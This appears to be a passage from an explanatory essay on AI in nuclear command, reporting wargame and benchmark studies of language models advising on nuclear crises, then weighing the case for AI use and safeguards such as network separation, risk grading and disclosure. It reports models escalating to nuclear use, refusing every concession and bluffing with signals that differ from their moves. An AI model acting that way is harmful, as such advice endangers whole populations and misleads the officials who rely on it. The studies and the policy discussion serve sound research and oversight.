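If officials use language models to summarise intelligence or draft options, it matters what advice the models tend to give. Two studies from 2024 gave early reasons for concern. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame, and found that most of them escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the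 experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an actual move. The signal and the move could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

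Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war occurred only three times. Two of these came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more extreme one, and Gemini chose it deliberately in the third. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This would be worrying in a tool for launch on warning, where time is always short. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might have caused part of the difference. There were also few games.

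In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked models many short questions, with no opponent. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the threat. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

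Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. The share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Across all eight models, this share averaged 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in the two countries' nuclear doctrines.

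The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and 24% of the questions produced both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If three officers each ask it the same question once, there is about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one gets that recommendation, and the officers may not realise that they got different advice.

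GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but chose them in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Part of the difference arises because a game gives a model many chances to use them, but a 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models played leaders facing an opponent that might also escalate, while models in the benchmark recommended what to do in a single decision.

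None of these models faced consequences, and a model may treat a game as a story or a contest to win. The same is partly true of human players in wargames. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their options left out choices such as consulting allies. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers.

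The results therefore can't show how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. They are better evidence of a model's weaknesses. If its advice changes when someone repeats a question, officials have reason to doubt its advice in a real crisis too. Good behaviour in a game would be less informative, because a real crisis might differ from the game in an important way. A military version of the model would also have its own instructions and documents, so the armed forces would have to test that version rather than rely on results from the public one.

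### The case for using AI

Supporters of AI can reply that the present system also makes mistakes, and that people already have more data than they can read. Cotton complained of terabytes of data that would otherwise "hit the floor". In the example of the snow-covered base, an analyst without image recognition could have looked at only a small part of the night's pictures. They might have missed the lorries, but might equally have missed real launchers or a photograph disproving a frightening report.

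Better software could also give leaders more time. If it combined sensor data two minutes faster, a president with ten minutes to decide might have twelve. The software could also reduce false alarms by recognising a faulty sensor or an object that doesn't move like a missile. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI might offset human bias by giving leaders a more balanced account of the facts. The crew of the USS Vincennes would have avoided a disaster if they had believed what their equipment correctly showed.

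Refusing AI could be dangerous if an enemy uses it. Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in networks faster than people can repair them, and jamming could block communication routes faster than an operator can find new ones. Neuman told the symposium that if the United States did not consider AI, "then we're going to lose".

These arguments are convincing for finding faulty equipment, defending networks and sorting images, where people can often check the results against real data. They are weaker for software that predicts what an enemy leader will do, because there are few real cases to learn from. Workshop participants counted such predictions among the risky uses.

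Saving time may also help less than it seems. Some participants feared that faster analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster, leaving them with no more time than before. Cotton's example also involves a president planning a strike, not one responding to incoming missiles. Planners have already prepared options for a surprise attack, so his tool would save the most time in slower crises, when the staff would probably have a couple of hours to do the work.

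The workshop report recommends comparing AI with other ways of getting the same result. A government could gain far more than two minutes by deciding not to launch on warning, though it would then have to rely on forces that can survive an attack. It could also install better radios or simplify its procedures.

### Barriers, risk assessment and disclosure

The simplest safeguard is to keep AI away from launch systems. Participants in the workshop suggested physically separating networks so that an AI agent could not spread from one to another, and barring AI from the most sensitive parts of nuclear command. Inspectors can check whether two networks are physically connected much more easily than they can check how a neural network will behave. But separating networks would not stop people from passing on false information. In the example of the misread image, a briefer would still take the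 mistake to decision-makers on paper.

Grading the risk of each use would address more of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo, proposes stricter oversight for warning and decision support than for modelling how warheads age. Evaluators would measure how often a model's output contains fabricated facts, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and have a team attack it to see how the software and the operators responded. These tests would provide more information about nuclear crews than a survey of cadets can.

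Deciding on the grades would be difficult, because the workshop participants described early warning as a low-stakes use, while the memo puts it among the most serious. Both views are reasonable if the participants had existing rule-based software in mind and the memo is about newer AI. An assessor would therefore have to grade the type of software as well as its purpose. In February 2025 the participants knew of no US guidance or agreed measures for doing this.

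Grading could also miss tools like Maven if officials assessed only the software they had labelled as nuclear. Disclosure would help. The rule Shanahan proposes for generative AI would be easy to follow and would let a president know that a language model had helped write the summary. But it would not have revealed the original mistake in the example, because the program that misread the lorries was an image classifier, not generative AI.

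A broader rule could cover every kind of AI, but a label saying "AI contributed to this assessment" would soon appear on almost everything, and people would stop noticing it. Listing the source of each important claim, the type of software involved, and the name of the person who checked it would be more useful. The president's briefer could then say that the reported dispersal rested on one photograph that nobody had examined.

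Tracing a claim to its source could take an hour, which is possible in a slow crisis but not in the few minutes after a missile warning. Shanahan therefore wants military and intelligence leaders to study in advance how AI tools feed into nuclear assessments, and to tell senior officials which errors are most likely and which would be most dangerous.
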